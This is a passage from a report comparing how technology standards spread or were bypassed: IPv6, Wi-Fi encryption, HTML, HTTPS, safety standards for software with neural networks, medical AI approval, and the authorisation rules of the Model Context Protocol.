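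IPv6 was supposed to make all of this unnecessary. Google publishes the share of its users who reach it over IPv6, which first exceeded half on 28 March 2026, at 50.10% (Ford 2026, *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority*). Engadget reports Google's latest figure as just under 51% on 17 October 2026. The share was about 33% on the same date in 2020, so it has grown by about three percentage points a year.

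These figures slightly overstate typical IPv6 use, because both of the 2026 dates were Saturdays and Google's share tends to rise at weekends, when fewer people connect from offices. Jacobs, in *IPv6 traffic reaches parity with IPv4 for the first time*, put the usual range after the March peak at 45 to 50%, and cited a Cloudflare estimate that IPv6 carries about 40% of internet traffic.

APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) puts worldwide IPv6 deployment at 42% on 23 April 2026. APNIC collects its samples through online adverts. Because Google may show many more of these in one country than in another on a given day, APNIC weights each country's result by its number of internet users. Google's and APNIC's figures for individual countries mostly agree, so the gap between their worldwide totals probably comes from this weighting. APNIC suggests treating the two totals as a likely range. Ford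 found that deployment ranged from 73% in France to 4% in Egypt.

So about half of users have the long-term solution, more than 30 years after the IETF first specified it.

### Emergency patch: Wi-Fi encryption

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published the original Wi-Fi standard in 1997. It included an encryption method called Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), because anyone within range of a wireless network can pick up its signal. People who switched WEP on were following the standard, but it did not protect them.

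WEP used a cipher called RC4, which turns a key into a long stream of random-looking bits and combines it with the message. The same stream must never encrypt two messages. If it does, an eavesdropper can combine the two encrypted messages so that the stream cancels out:

(P₁ ⊕ K) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ K) = P₁ ⊕ P₂

P₁ and P₂ are the messages, K is the stream, and ⊕ means comparing two strings bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ. The result depends only on the messages, so anyone who knows or guesses one can work out the other.

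WEP's designers tried to prevent this by adding a changing 24-bit number to the key for each packet. That gives about 16.8 million (2²⁴) streams. A network that sends 1,500-byte packets at 11 megabits per second sends one every 1.1 milliseconds, so it uses up all the numbers in about five hours. If devices pick the numbers at random, a repeat becomes more likely than not after about 4,800 packets, or about five seconds.

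In August 2001, Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir published a more serious flaw. Some of the 24-bit numbers made RC4's output reveal information about the key itself, so an eavesdropper who collected enough packets could recover it. Free software that did this appeared within weeks.

The IEEE was already working on a replacement, but it used a stronger cipher that many existing Wi-Fi chips could not run. The Wi-Fi Alliance, an industry association, took the parts of the unfinished standard that older hardware could run, announced them in October 2002 as Wi-Fi Protected Access (WPA), and began certifying products in spring 2003. Owners of many older devices could install WPA as a software update.

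WPA kept RC4 but mixed a new key for every packet and extended the changing number from 24 bits to 48. At the rate above, the numbers would last nearly 10,000 years. WPA also added a check against tampering, but the check was weak because old chips had little computing power to spare. To compensate, the designers required a network to shut down for a minute if it detected two forged packets within a minute. This stopped attackers from guessing repeatedly but gave them a way to knock a network offline.

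The IEEE finished the full standard in June 2004, and the Wi-Fi Alliance required it, under the name WPA2, in newly certified products from March 2006. The interim patch had come less than two years after the 2001 attack, and the full standard just under three. Researchers found a partial attack on the interim method in 2008, when its successor was already widely available. The temporary fix could safely be imperfect because the permanent one, unlike IPv6, arrived on time.

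Neither fix protected equipment that nobody updated. In 2005 intruders broke into the systems of TJX, an American retailer, through a wireless network that still used WEP, and eventually took details of at least 45 million payment cards. Canadian investigators criticised the company for moving to WPA too slowly. The payment-card industry did not require shops to stop using WEP altogether until mid-2010, nine years after researchers broke it.

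### Loss of control: HTML

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) lost control of its main standard, HTML, the language used to write web pages. After finishing version 4.01 in December 1999, the W3C stopped extending HTML and turned to XHTML, a version based on the stricter format XML.

HTML and XML treat mistakes differently. If an author starts bold text, then starts italics, and ends the bold before the italics, that is an error in HTML, but browsers work around it and display the page. A browser that reads the same page as XML has to stop at the error and may show the visitor an error message instead. Millions of pages contained mistakes like this. The first draft of XHTML 2, which the W3C published in 2002, also dropped compatibility with earlier HTML, so authors would have had to rewrite their pages for it.

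At a W3C workshop in June 2004, the browser makers Mozilla and Opera proposed extending HTML to support web applications. Participants voted 14 to 8 against the proposal. Within days the two companies and Apple announced a new group, the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG), and continued the work there. Earlier HTML standards had included little on error handling, so browser developers had to experiment with other browsers and copy their behaviour. The WHATWG specified how a browser should handle any page, including one with errors.

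Tim Berners-Lee, the W3C's director, conceded in 2006 that the attempt to move the web to XML all at once had not worked. In 2007 the W3C started a new HTML group, which used the WHATWG's text as its starting point. The W3C announced the end of the XHTML 2 group in 2009 and published HTML5 as an official recommendation in October 2014.

By then there were two versions of HTML. The WHATWG updated its text continuously, while the W3C issued numbered editions that differed from it in places, and developers could not be sure which to follow. In May 2019, 15 years after the vote, the two bodies agreed that the WHATWG would maintain the only text, and that the W3C would contribute to it and endorse periodic snapshots.

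By the earlier test for bypass, this was closer to substitution, because XHTML 2 never became a finished standard and browser makers supplied another that served much of the same purpose. The agreement gave developers one text that matched what browsers do. It also confirmed that browser makers have the final say, since Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla make up the WHATWG's steering group. Anyone may propose a change, but web developers and people who rely on accessibility features have to persuade companies that can decline to implement it.

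### Enforcement by a gatekeeper: web encryption

Browsers have supported encrypted connections, known as HTTPS, since the mid-1990s, but for two decades most websites used them only for payments and logins, if at all. A site had to buy a certificate from a certificate authority, a company that vouches for a site's identity, then install it and remember to renew it. The site paid for and maintained the certificate, but its visitors got most of the protection.

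After Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance in 2013, the IETF declared that such monitoring was an attack and that protocol designers should counter it. It could not make websites encrypt, and its members did not fully agree on whether to try. In 2015 it published HTTP/2, a faster version of the web's main protocol, and left encryption optional. The major browser makers then supported HTTP/2 only on encrypted connections, so in practice a site had to encrypt to get the extra speed.

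Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, opened to the public in December 2015 and removed most of the cost of getting a certificate. Its certificates are free, and software on a website's server requests them and renews them before they expire. When the server asks for a certificate, Let's Encrypt replies with a random value, which the server places at an agreed location on the site. Let's Encrypt checks that location to confirm that the requester controls the site, then issues the certificate.

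Browser makers also put pressure on websites that had not adopted encryption. From January 2017, Google's Chrome labelled unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they had fields for passwords or card details. In July 2018, Chrome extended the label to all unencrypted pages.

In Firefox data tracked by Let's Encrypt, HTTPS accounted for less than 40% of page loads when the service opened, 58% in June 2017 and 81% in February 2020. Google has reported a higher share for Chrome, 95 to 99% by around 2020, with little change since. As with IPv6, the two figures cover different users. By either measure, HTTPS gained more in about five years than in the previous twenty. Free certificates, warnings and HTTP/2 arrived so close together that nobody can say how much each contributed, and some large sites would have switched anyway.

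Encryption protects a page on its way to the visitor, but a fraudulent site can get a free certificate as easily as a bank can. Many people took the padlock symbol to mean that a site was trustworthy, and Chrome replaced it in 2023 partly for that reason. Encryption coverage also has gaps, such as the settings pages of home routers, which have no public name for a certificate authority to check.

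This case is the closest of the four to a safety standard, because it involved asking companies to spend money on protecting other people. It worked because people reached nearly every website through browsers made by a few companies, which could tighten the rules in small steps. Those companies were also willing to do so, which the IETF could not have ensured.

### What makes a protocol succeed

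Thaler and Aboba (2008) used eight case studies to look for the general conditions that make a protocol succeed. They wrote *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* for the Internet Architecture Board, the committee that oversees the internet's design. They call a protocol successful if it meets its original goals and is widely deployed, and "wildly successful" if it far outgrows those goals.

A protocol's early success depended most on whether it met a real need and whether early adopters would benefit even if nobody else joined them. Its benefits had to outweigh the expense and effort of adopting it, ideally for each organisation that had to change something. Openly available code and specifications helped when rival protocols were otherwise similar. Good technical design had little effect on early success. Security also had little effect, since attackers often take an interest only once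 a protocol is popular. Design, security and room for extension become important later, when engineers have to fix a protocol that is already widely used.

The conditions fit the four cases fairly well:

| Change | Gain for an early adopter | Could it adopt alone? | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NAT requirements | Small for the manufacturer; most of the gain goes to application developers | Yes | Patchy support |
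| WPA | Better encryption on equipment already in use | Yes, one network at a time | Quick adoption, with old devices left behind |
| XHTML 2 | Almost none without browser support | No | Abandoned |
| HTML5 | New features, while old pages keep working | Largely | General use |
| HTTPS before 2015 | Modest, and the site pays | Yes | Minority of page loads |
| HTTPS after 2018 | No warning, and access to HTTP/2 | Yes | Large majority of page loads |

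HTTPS is the most informative case. A site could always adopt it alone, so incremental deployment can't explain why it stalled or why it later took off. The balance of cost and benefit for the site changed. In the adoption rule from the previous section, free certificates lowered c, and browser warnings penalised any site that didn't adopt HTTPS. Thaler and Aboba allow for this kind of change when they mention that a government or another body can supply incentives, citing a Japanese programme to encourage IPv6.

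The good fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Thaler and Aboba drew their conditions partly from NAT and WEP, so those two were bound to match. Only XHTML 2 and the later history of HTTPS come close to an independent test, and in both the outcome was known before anyone applied the conditions, which makes it easy to decide that a successful protocol met a real need.

Thaler and Aboba also count WEP as a success because it was easy to deploy and had no rival. This conflicts with their own definition of success, since WEP's original goal was privacy comparable to a cable's and it did not provide that. Wide use suggests that a protocol for moving data is probably doing its job, but it is much weaker evidence for a security protocol, which can be in use everywhere and protect nobody. The same caution applies when they suggest asking whether the market should decide first. A wrong choice of interface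 wastes money and time, but a wrong choice of security method can also harm people who had no part in choosing it, as happened to TJX's customers, while the market decides.

### The standards nobody remembers

These four cases are well known because something went wrong. Most standards have had no comparable failure. DHCP, for example, the protocol that gives a device an address when it joins a network, works many times a day in homes and offices around the world, and few people outside networking have heard of it.

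Published cases can greatly overstate how often companies bypass standards, because writers find conflict more interesting than compliance. Suppose, for illustration, that companies bypass 50 of 1,000 standards and follow the other 950. If writers discuss 60% of the bypassed standards and 2% of the followed ones, the published record will contain 30 cases of bypass and 19 of compliance. A reader who counts those cases would conclude that companies bypass about 61% of standards, when the true figure is 5%.

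Case studies of success have a related weakness. Showing that every successful protocol was easy to deploy in stages proves little unless the failures were harder to deploy. Thaler and Aboba strengthen their argument by including two failures. One was a method for sending a single stream to many networks at once, which required every router on the path to support it. The other was an early system for browsing on mobile phones, which required royalties and often the phone company's help to add a new site. But they describe their cases as "only a sampling", sufficient to justify their conclusions, and don't explain how they chose them. A reader can't tell how many equally good cases would have supported the opposite conclusion.

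A better method would follow every standard that a body issued in a given year, including those nobody adopted. This would be slow but feasible for internet protocols, because the RFC series is public and researchers can often detect from outside which protocols a network uses.

It is harder to count how often safety standards work and how often people bypass them. When a standard prevents an accident, the success goes unrecorded. A bypass can go unrecorded too, as when office workers quietly get round a password rule and nothing bad happens for years. The famous cases may therefore overstate or understate how often people bypass safety standards, and counting more famous cases would not show which.

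## Software safety standards written before machine learning

When software controls a train's doors or a car's brakes, a programming mistake can kill people. Several industries have detailed standards for such software, chiefly IEC 61508 for industrial control systems (current edition 2010), ISO 26262 for cars (2018) and DO-178C for aircraft (2011). They rely on engineers programming each function from a written requirement. A neural network gets its behaviour from training on examples instead, and several of the checks in these standards don't work on it.

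IEC 61508 is the general standard, and ISO 26262 adapts it for cars. Both are voluntary, though industry follows IEC 61508 worldwide, according to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022). DO-178C has more force because aviation authorities accept it as a way to get software approved, and manufacturers rarely use another.

### From a hazard to a line of code

Consider the doors of a metro train. Engineers first work out what harm a faulty door controller could do and how likely it is. From this they set a safety integrity level (SIL), which corresponds to a maximum rate of dangerous failures. For functions in continuous use, the bands are:

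| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | For one unit running constantly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | One every 11 to 110 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | One every 110 to 1,100 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | One every 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | One every 11,000 to 110,000 years |

On the Copenhagen Metro, door management is SIL 3, according to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The interlocking, which keeps trains off conflicting routes, is SIL 4.

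The engineers then write a requirement, for example that the doors must stay locked while the train is moving. They break it into smaller requirements until each is simple enough to program. The standards also call for traceability, which means that an assessor can follow each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. This exposes missing functions and code that matches no requirement.

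Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Its strictest common form, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. If a train's doors open only when the train has stopped and the driver has pressed a button, three tests are enough: one with both conditions true and two with only one of them true, a different one each time. DO-178C requires this coverage for the most critical software, and IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 highly recommend it at their top levels.

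Engineers can estimate how often a relay will wear out, but nobody can calculate in advance how often software will fail, because its failures come from human mistakes. For software, the integrity level therefore determines how rigorous the work has to be. ISO 26262 has its own levels, from A to D. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) gives the example of error handling. The standard highly recommends graceful degradation, which keeps a reduced service running after a fault, from level C upwards, but independent parallel systems only at level D. DO-178C grades software from E to A, according to how badly its failure could affect the aircraft.

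### Where a neural network fails to fit

Now suppose the function is to detect pedestrians in images from a car's camera. The top-level requirement is easy to write, but the more detailed requirements below it are not. Salay and colleagues, building on work by Spanfelner and others, argue that people recognise pedestrians partly from examples, so it may be impossible to define a pedestrian completely with rules. Developers use a training set instead, but it can't contain every person in every posture and light.

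Salay and colleagues suggest partial specifications, such as a rule that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) describes how developers could use such rules to guide training, check the finished network and reject impossible outputs while the car is running. The rules would catch some errors, but a detector could satisfy the height rule and still fail to detect any children.

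Safety requirements are also hard to trace through a neural network. Its behaviour comes from a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts together, so an assessor can't point to the weights that carry out a requirement about children or cyclists. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) compares conventional software to an engine, whose parts engineers can check separately, and most machine-learning systems to the human body. Retraining the network, even on the same data, may also produce a very different internal structure, so a developer can't easily reuse an earlier assessment.

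Structural coverage fails because a network can pass too easily. The program that runs a network performs much the same multiplications and additions whatever the image shows, so a few images can exercise nearly every line of it and reveal almost nothing about which pedestrians the network misses. A developer could therefore meet the requirement as written without achieving its purpose. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* proposes measuring coverage of the possible inputs instead. This fits the purpose better, but someone has to decide which differences between street scenes matter.

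Salay and colleagues reviewed the 34 techniques that ISO 26262 listed for individual software units and judged that about 40% did not apply to trained components. Others, such as testing values at the edge of the permitted range, applied unchanged. However, most of the applicable techniques that the standard highly recommends were for the lower integrity levels. The 40% figure is a rough measure of the misfit because it counts a rule against reusing variable names the same as a major testing method. For rules like that one, Salay and colleagues propose that the standard require the purpose, such as clear code, without specifying the technique.

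### The entry on artificial intelligence in IEC 61508

IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard, does mention artificial intelligence. According to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, it makes no recommendation for or against AI at SIL 1 and recommends against it at SIL 2, 3 and 4. Pouget and Zuhdi similarly report that the standard recommends against AI in safety-critical systems because AI components are hard to verify.

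Both descriptions are broader than the entry. *AI at work* (Becker, Junginger and colleagues, 2021) identifies it as a line in a table of techniques. The line concerns AI for correcting faults, such as a program that detects a broken sensor and works out how to operate without it, and was not written with pedestrian detectors in mind. The paper also points out that another part of the same standard describes AI as a very efficient way to predict and correct faults.

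"Not recommended" is also weaker than a ban, so a company that puts a neural network into a SIL 2 function has not automatically broken the standard. Its engineers are supposed to explain why they used the technique and get the assessor's agreement. This can be hard in practice, because the assessor has no agreed method for judging the explanation.

The European railway software standard, EN 50716, has a broader entry that names machine learning. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* describes a planned amendment that would give examples of AI in functions that are not safety-critical. The amendment would also clarify that the entry does not strictly apply to the tools engineers use to develop software.

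### How long testing would take

Without a full specification, a developer might try to show that a network is safe simply by running it. Suppose the target is fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the threshold for SIL 3. If failures happen at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is

P = e^(−λT)

To claim the target with 95% confidence, the developer needs a test so long that a system failing at exactly 10⁻⁷ per hour would have only a 5% chance of getting through it without a failure:

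e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln 20 ÷ λ ≈ 3.0 ÷ 10⁻⁷ = 3 × 10⁷ hours

One unit running continuously would take about 3,400 years. If it failed dangerously once in that time, the total would rise to about 4.7 × 10⁷ hours, or 5,400 years.

The calculation assumes that failures are independent, test conditions match real use, testers notice every dangerous failure and the software never changes. After an update, the developer has to restart the count of test hours or argue that the earlier hours still apply. A fleet can accumulate the hours faster than a single car. Ten thousand cars that each drive for an hour a day would take a little over eight years, but they would share the road with the public before anyone knew whether they were safe enough.

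The same arithmetic applies to hand-written software, as Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA pointed out in 1993. Conventional software reaches high integrity levels mainly through the requirements, reviews and coverage described above. A network lacks much of that evidence. Testing can't realistically replace it at SIL 3, but might for less demanding targets. Demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour takes 3 × 10⁵ failure-free hours, which a hundred units could complete in about four months.

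*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* reports that AI models typically aim for 80 to 99% accuracy, far short of what railway integrity levels demand, and that railways therefore do not currently use AI in functions that must meet those levels. The gap is real, but accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct, while the integrity levels limit failures per hour. A detector that is 99% accurate and checks ten images a second makes 360 errors an hour. Most may do no harm because the next image corrects them, but a few may last for many images. Engineers have to work out how often errors lead to an accident before they can compare accuracy with a failure rate.

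### How products with learned components reach use

The simplest solution is to base the safety claim on a conventional device. Suppose a warehouse truck steered by a neural network travels at 1.5 metres per second, and a laser scanner built to the existing standards cuts the drive when anything comes within two metres. If the truck takes half a second to react and then brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it stops within 1.9 metres. The network can't override the scanner, so it needs no integrity level for avoiding collisions.

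This is compliance under the earlier test for bypass, because the requirement applies to the collision protection and the scanner meets it. But the method needs a simple safe action and a hazard that a simple device can detect. A car that stops abruptly on a motorway may cause a crash, and its monitor might also need a neural network to tell a pedestrian from a drifting plastic bag.

Car makers have more often relied on the driver. SAE International, an engineering association, classifies driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, but a person must take over on request. At Level 4, it needs no human backup within its operating area. The levels describe what the driver and the car are each supposed to do, not how safe the car is.

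A watchful driver lowers the integrity level the software needs. Under ISO 26262, a hazard that is often present and could kill gets level D if fewer than 90% of drivers could prevent the harm, level C if at least 90% could, and level B if at least 99% could. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) concludes that an assistance system normally needs no integrity level if a human can always override it.

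People are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely needs intervention. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, notes that researchers have studied this weakness for decades, and describes at least two fatal crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, failed to recognise an obstacle and the driver did not react. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers. In April 2024 the American road safety regulator reported at least 13 fatal crashes to which foreseeable misuse of the system had apparently contributed.

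ISO 26262 requires manufacturers to address reasonably foreseeable misuse. If a manufacturer knows that many drivers stop watching the road and does little about it, the requirement applies but the manufacturer hasn't met it, and nothing else protects road users. Doing this across many cars would bypass the standard. If a camera tracks the driver's eyes and the car slows down when the driver looks away, the claim that a human is in control is much easier to defend. Both designs count as Level 2, so the label doesn't show whether a manufacturer has complied.

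Some systems fall outside the standards. In March 2018 an experimental Uber vehicle killed a woman who was wheeling her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Ladkin, the system sensed her but kept changing its classification of her during the last five seconds, and Uber had disabled the braking system that Volvo had installed. Uber's 40 test vehicles had been involved in 37 incidents in a year and a half. ISO 26262 covers systems in series production vehicles, so it did not apply to Uber's experimental system, and Uber did not bypass it.

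Companies can't exempt a system from IEC 61508 just by calling it advisory. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* lists decision-support tools among the systems the standard can apply to, if wrong information from them could affect safety. A chatbot that helps a chemical plant's operators decide whether to shut down a reactor could meet that description. Nobody has published a count of such uses, so it is hard to say whether companies often bypass the standard this way.

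### Safety cases and the newer standards

ISO 26262 defines hazards as the result of malfunctions, but a car can fail to detect a truck and crash even when every part works as designed. Salay and colleagues recommended a broader definition in 2017. ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, covers harm that occurs without a malfunction, including harm from sensors or algorithms inadequate for the situation. Developers classify driving situations as known or unknown, and as safe or hazardous. They then redesign or restrict the system to reduce the known hazards, and search for unknown ones through simulation and road tests. Because they can't count the hazards they haven't found, they still need to argue that they have searched enough.

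UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles first published in 2020, centres on a safety case, which the developer has to write. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

The main claim for a hypothetical driverless shuttle might be that it poses an acceptable risk to pedestrians on one route at up to 20 kilometres per hour. One supporting claim would be that it detects people early enough to stop. The developer would back this with test results from the route in daylight, darkness and rain, and would explain why those tests represent real conditions. An assessor could object that the tests included few wheelchair users, and the developer would then have to collect more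 evidence or narrow the claim. Once the shuttle was in service, the developer would have reason to revisit the argument after every near miss.

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) argues for using assurance cases with machine learning instead of fixed rules that tie techniques to integrity levels. Assurance cases suit neural networks because developers can choose evidence that fits the system, but this freedom also lets them choose evidence that makes the system look safer than it is. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which the document only confirms a decision already made.

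Safety cases have failed with conventional technology. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case, completed the year before, had missed the danger, largely because those responsible assumed that an aircraft with about 30 years of service was safe. A safety case can adequately replace the older checks only if someone independent can reject it. UL 4600 calls for independent assessment but is voluntary in the United States. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks in Texas, has adopted the safety-case method, and AI companies are adapting it for their most capable models.

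Committees have meanwhile been writing standards specifically about AI:

| Document | Subject | Latest status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published December 2024; under revision |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and functional safety in general | Published January 2024; guidance only |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Successor to TR 5469, with requirements | Part 3 in draft; comments closed April 2026 |
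| IEC 61508, third edition | Functional safety in general | Final vote closes 13 November 2026 |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Machine learning in aviation | Still a draft in 2025 |

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), runs to 172 pages. It covers the principles of machine learning but does not go into detail on particular methods such as deep neural networks, which most cars use to interpret camera images. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026 and registered a new part on 7 October 2026. The new part has general requirements for AI safety in vehicles and is intended as the foundation for later parts on specific methods.

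The new edition of IEC 61508 will replace the old caution about AI with technology classes. Engineers can assess Class I AI with existing methods. Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for Class III. In the draft that BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3* reproduces, the general part applies to Class I software by itself, but to Class II only in combination with TS 22440, which is not yet finished. Engineers can assign an integrity level to the hardware that runs the software, even for Class III. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* expects publication in early 2027, about 17 years after the last edition.

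DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists three uses that TS 22440 covers: AI inside a safety function, conventional protection around an AI system, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The warehouse truck is an example of the second, which the older standards already handled well. The difficult cases are neural networks that perform the safety function themselves.

Ladkin doubts that TR 5469 correctly describes systems that use AI. The report separates an AI model, which holds knowledge, from a conventional algorithm that uses the model, for example to make a prediction. In a NASA experiment from the early 2000s, a neural network adjusted an F-15's controls so that the pilot could keep flying after losing some control surfaces. The network was part of the controller and its output went to the aircraft's controls, so Ladkin concludes that the report's scheme does not fit. However,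 he considered only prediction as an output, and a broader reading of the report might accommodate the F-15. Ladkin also notes that courts and other organisations treat even guidance documents as a sign of how the profession thinks work should be done, so someone could cite TR 5469 against a company even though the report contains no requirements.

### Approval before sale

In the United States, car makers certify their own vehicles against federal safety rules, which contain no general test of how well a car drives itself. Aircraft makers need approval before an aircraft can enter service, and a failure that could destroy an airliner must normally have a probability below about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. If a neural network could cause such a failure, showing that it meets this limit would take 340,000 years of testing, according to the testing calculation. So airliners in service don't depend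 on neural networks for critical functions.

Aviation has allowed some designs produced by a computer. ACAS X, a newer collision-warning system for pilots, takes its advice from tables that a computer optimised in advance. The tables don't change in flight, and engineers can check them against very large numbers of simulated encounters. The drafts of ARP6983/ED-324 take a similarly cautious approach, covering networks that developers train and then freeze before installation. NASA's F-15 system would not qualify because it continued to learn in flight.

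The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also reviews most higher-risk medical devices before sale, but it has authorised more than 1,000 with AI. In 2018 it approved IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting them. In a study of 900 patients, the software correctly identified 87% of those with more than mild disease and 90% of those without it. An error rate above one in ten would be unacceptable in a flight control but can be acceptable in screening, because many patients would otherwise have no examination and a missed case may be caught at the next one. A trial of 900 patients can also establish a detection rate near 87%, whereas no trial could recruit enough patients to establish a failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

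The approval process discouraged improvements to medical AI because manufacturers might need a new review each time they retrained their software. In December 2022, Congress authorised predetermined change control plans to address this, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI devices two years later. A manufacturer submits the plan with the original device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks.

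For example, the maker of a retinal scanner might plan to support a new camera. The plan could require a test on 1,000 new images and forbid release if the detection rate falls below 85%. If the update passes, the company can release it without another application, but it has to go back to the FDA if it wants the software to detect a different disease. The plan addresses the problem that the test-hours calculation exposed with changing software, because the company and the regulator agree in advance on what evidence an update needs. ISO has since published guidance, *Medical devices* (2026), on applying the industry's risk-management standard to machine learning.

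So prior approval mainly kept neural networks out of critical functions in aviation, while in medicine it let many in and controlled how they changed. The type of approval explains only part of the difference. Aircraft designers lost little by refusing neural networks, because conventional software already flew aircraft well, but it never worked well enough at reading retinal photographs or recognising pedestrians. FDA authorisation is also less demanding than it may sound. Most AI devices reach the market because the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to an existing product, often without a new clinical trial, and a doctor usually checks the device's output.

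Approval also depends on what a manufacturer says its product is for. Software sold to diagnose a disease is a medical device, but a general-purpose chatbot usually is not, even if millions of people describe their symptoms to it.

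## The Model Context Protocol, adopted before its security rules were settled

AI models need to work with other software, such as calendars, code repositories and customer databases, even if, as Roberts and Ziosi observed, they may seldom need to work with each other. If five AI applications each connect to 20 services in their own way, developers have to write 100 connections. With a shared protocol they write 25, one for each application and one for each service. The AI company Anthropic published such a protocol, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024.

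Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts downloads of the official MCP software libraries at more than 400 million a month, four times as many as at the start of the year. Automated systems often download the same library repeatedly, so this doesn't show how many people use MCP, but it is clearly a de facto standard. The first version did not require remote servers to have a login, and a login is still optional four revisions later.

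### One request, from question to database

Suppose an accounts clerk asks an AI assistant which of a customer's invoices are overdue. The assistant contains an MCP client, and her company runs an MCP server that provides access to its accounts database. The client gets a list of the server's tools, including one that finds invoices. The list gives each tool's name, description and required inputs.

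The assistant gives this list to the model along with the clerk's question. The model can't run the tool itself, so it produces text that names the tool and fills in the customer's name. The client sends this to the server as a request. The server searches the database and returns the invoices, and the model uses them to write its answer.

So far, nothing has established who is asking. If the server is on the internet, anyone who finds its address could send the same request. MCP's solution is OAuth, a family of IETF specifications that lets an application act for a user without learning the user's password. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the current specification, a login works like this:

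1. The client contacts the MCP server without permission. The server refuses, and tells the client where to find its authorisation server, a system that handles logins.
2. The client identifies itself to the authorisation server and opens the login page in the clerk's browser.
3. The clerk logs in and agrees to let the assistant read invoices.
4. The authorisation server sends a one-time code back to the client through the browser.
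5. The client exchanges the code for an access token, proving that it is the same program that started the login.
6. The client includes the token in every later request to the MCP server.

Identity and permission need checking at several points along the way:

| Where | What to check | What could happen otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authorisation server | Who the user is and which application is asking | Another program poses as the assistant |
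| Delivery of the one-time code | The code goes to the application that the user approved | Someone else receives the code |
| MCP server | The token is valid, was issued for this server and covers this action | A token for the calendar opens the accounts |
| Database | This user may see these records | The clerk can read the directors' salaries |

The OAuth login doesn't settle the last check, because the clerk's token works only at the MCP server, which needs its own way into the database. If the server uses one account that can read everything, its developer must make sure each user sees only the records they're allowed to see. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that the relationships between these systems can span several organisations, so no single company may be responsible for all the checks. Even if all the checks work, they establish only that the assistant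 is allowed to read invoices. Approval prompts are meant to establish that the clerk wanted it to.

### Why a login seemed unnecessary

MCP began as a way to connect an AI application to tools on the user's own computer, according to *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The application starts the MCP server as another program on the same machine, and the two exchange messages without using a network, so nobody elsewhere can contact the server directly. A login would add little, because the server normally runs with the user's own permissions and a program that can reach it can usually open the user's files anyway. If the server needs a password for a database, it can read one stored on the computer.

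This reasoning fails when the server moves online, because it then has to tell its users apart and strangers can try to contact it. A developer can easily make this move without noticing the risk. Suppose she has a local server that uses her database password, and she puts it on the internet so that her colleagues can use it too. The server still works as before, but anyone who finds it can now read the database through her account.

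### Four revisions of the login rules

The specification follows the IETF's convention for requirements. "MUST" marks something compulsory, "SHOULD" marks something a developer may leave out for a good reason, and "OPTIONAL" marks a free choice.

The Model Context Protocol's revision of 26 March 2025, released less than five months after the first version, added rules for logging in with OAuth. It required clients to use PKCE, which proves that the same program started and finished a login. It also recommended dynamic client registration, which lets an application register itself with a server that has never seen it. Registering every application by hand would have been impractical, since any application might connect to any server.

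Authorisation is optional in this revision, and a remote server that has it SHOULD follow the OAuth rules. Zhou and colleagues overstate this when they describe OAuth as mandatory for remote servers from this revision on.

After the June 2025 revision, MCP servers no longer had to issue tokens or authenticate users, because a separate authorisation server did both, according to Parecki (2025), an OAuth specialist. This made it easier for companies to use the login systems they already had. Clients also had to state which MCP server they wanted a token for, because a malicious server might otherwise obtain a token and use it elsewhere (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

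In November 2025, the maintainers began to prefer that a client publish a description of itself at a web address and use that address as its identity. The authorisation server could then look up where the client expected to receive its codes. Automatic registration became a fallback, mainly for older systems.

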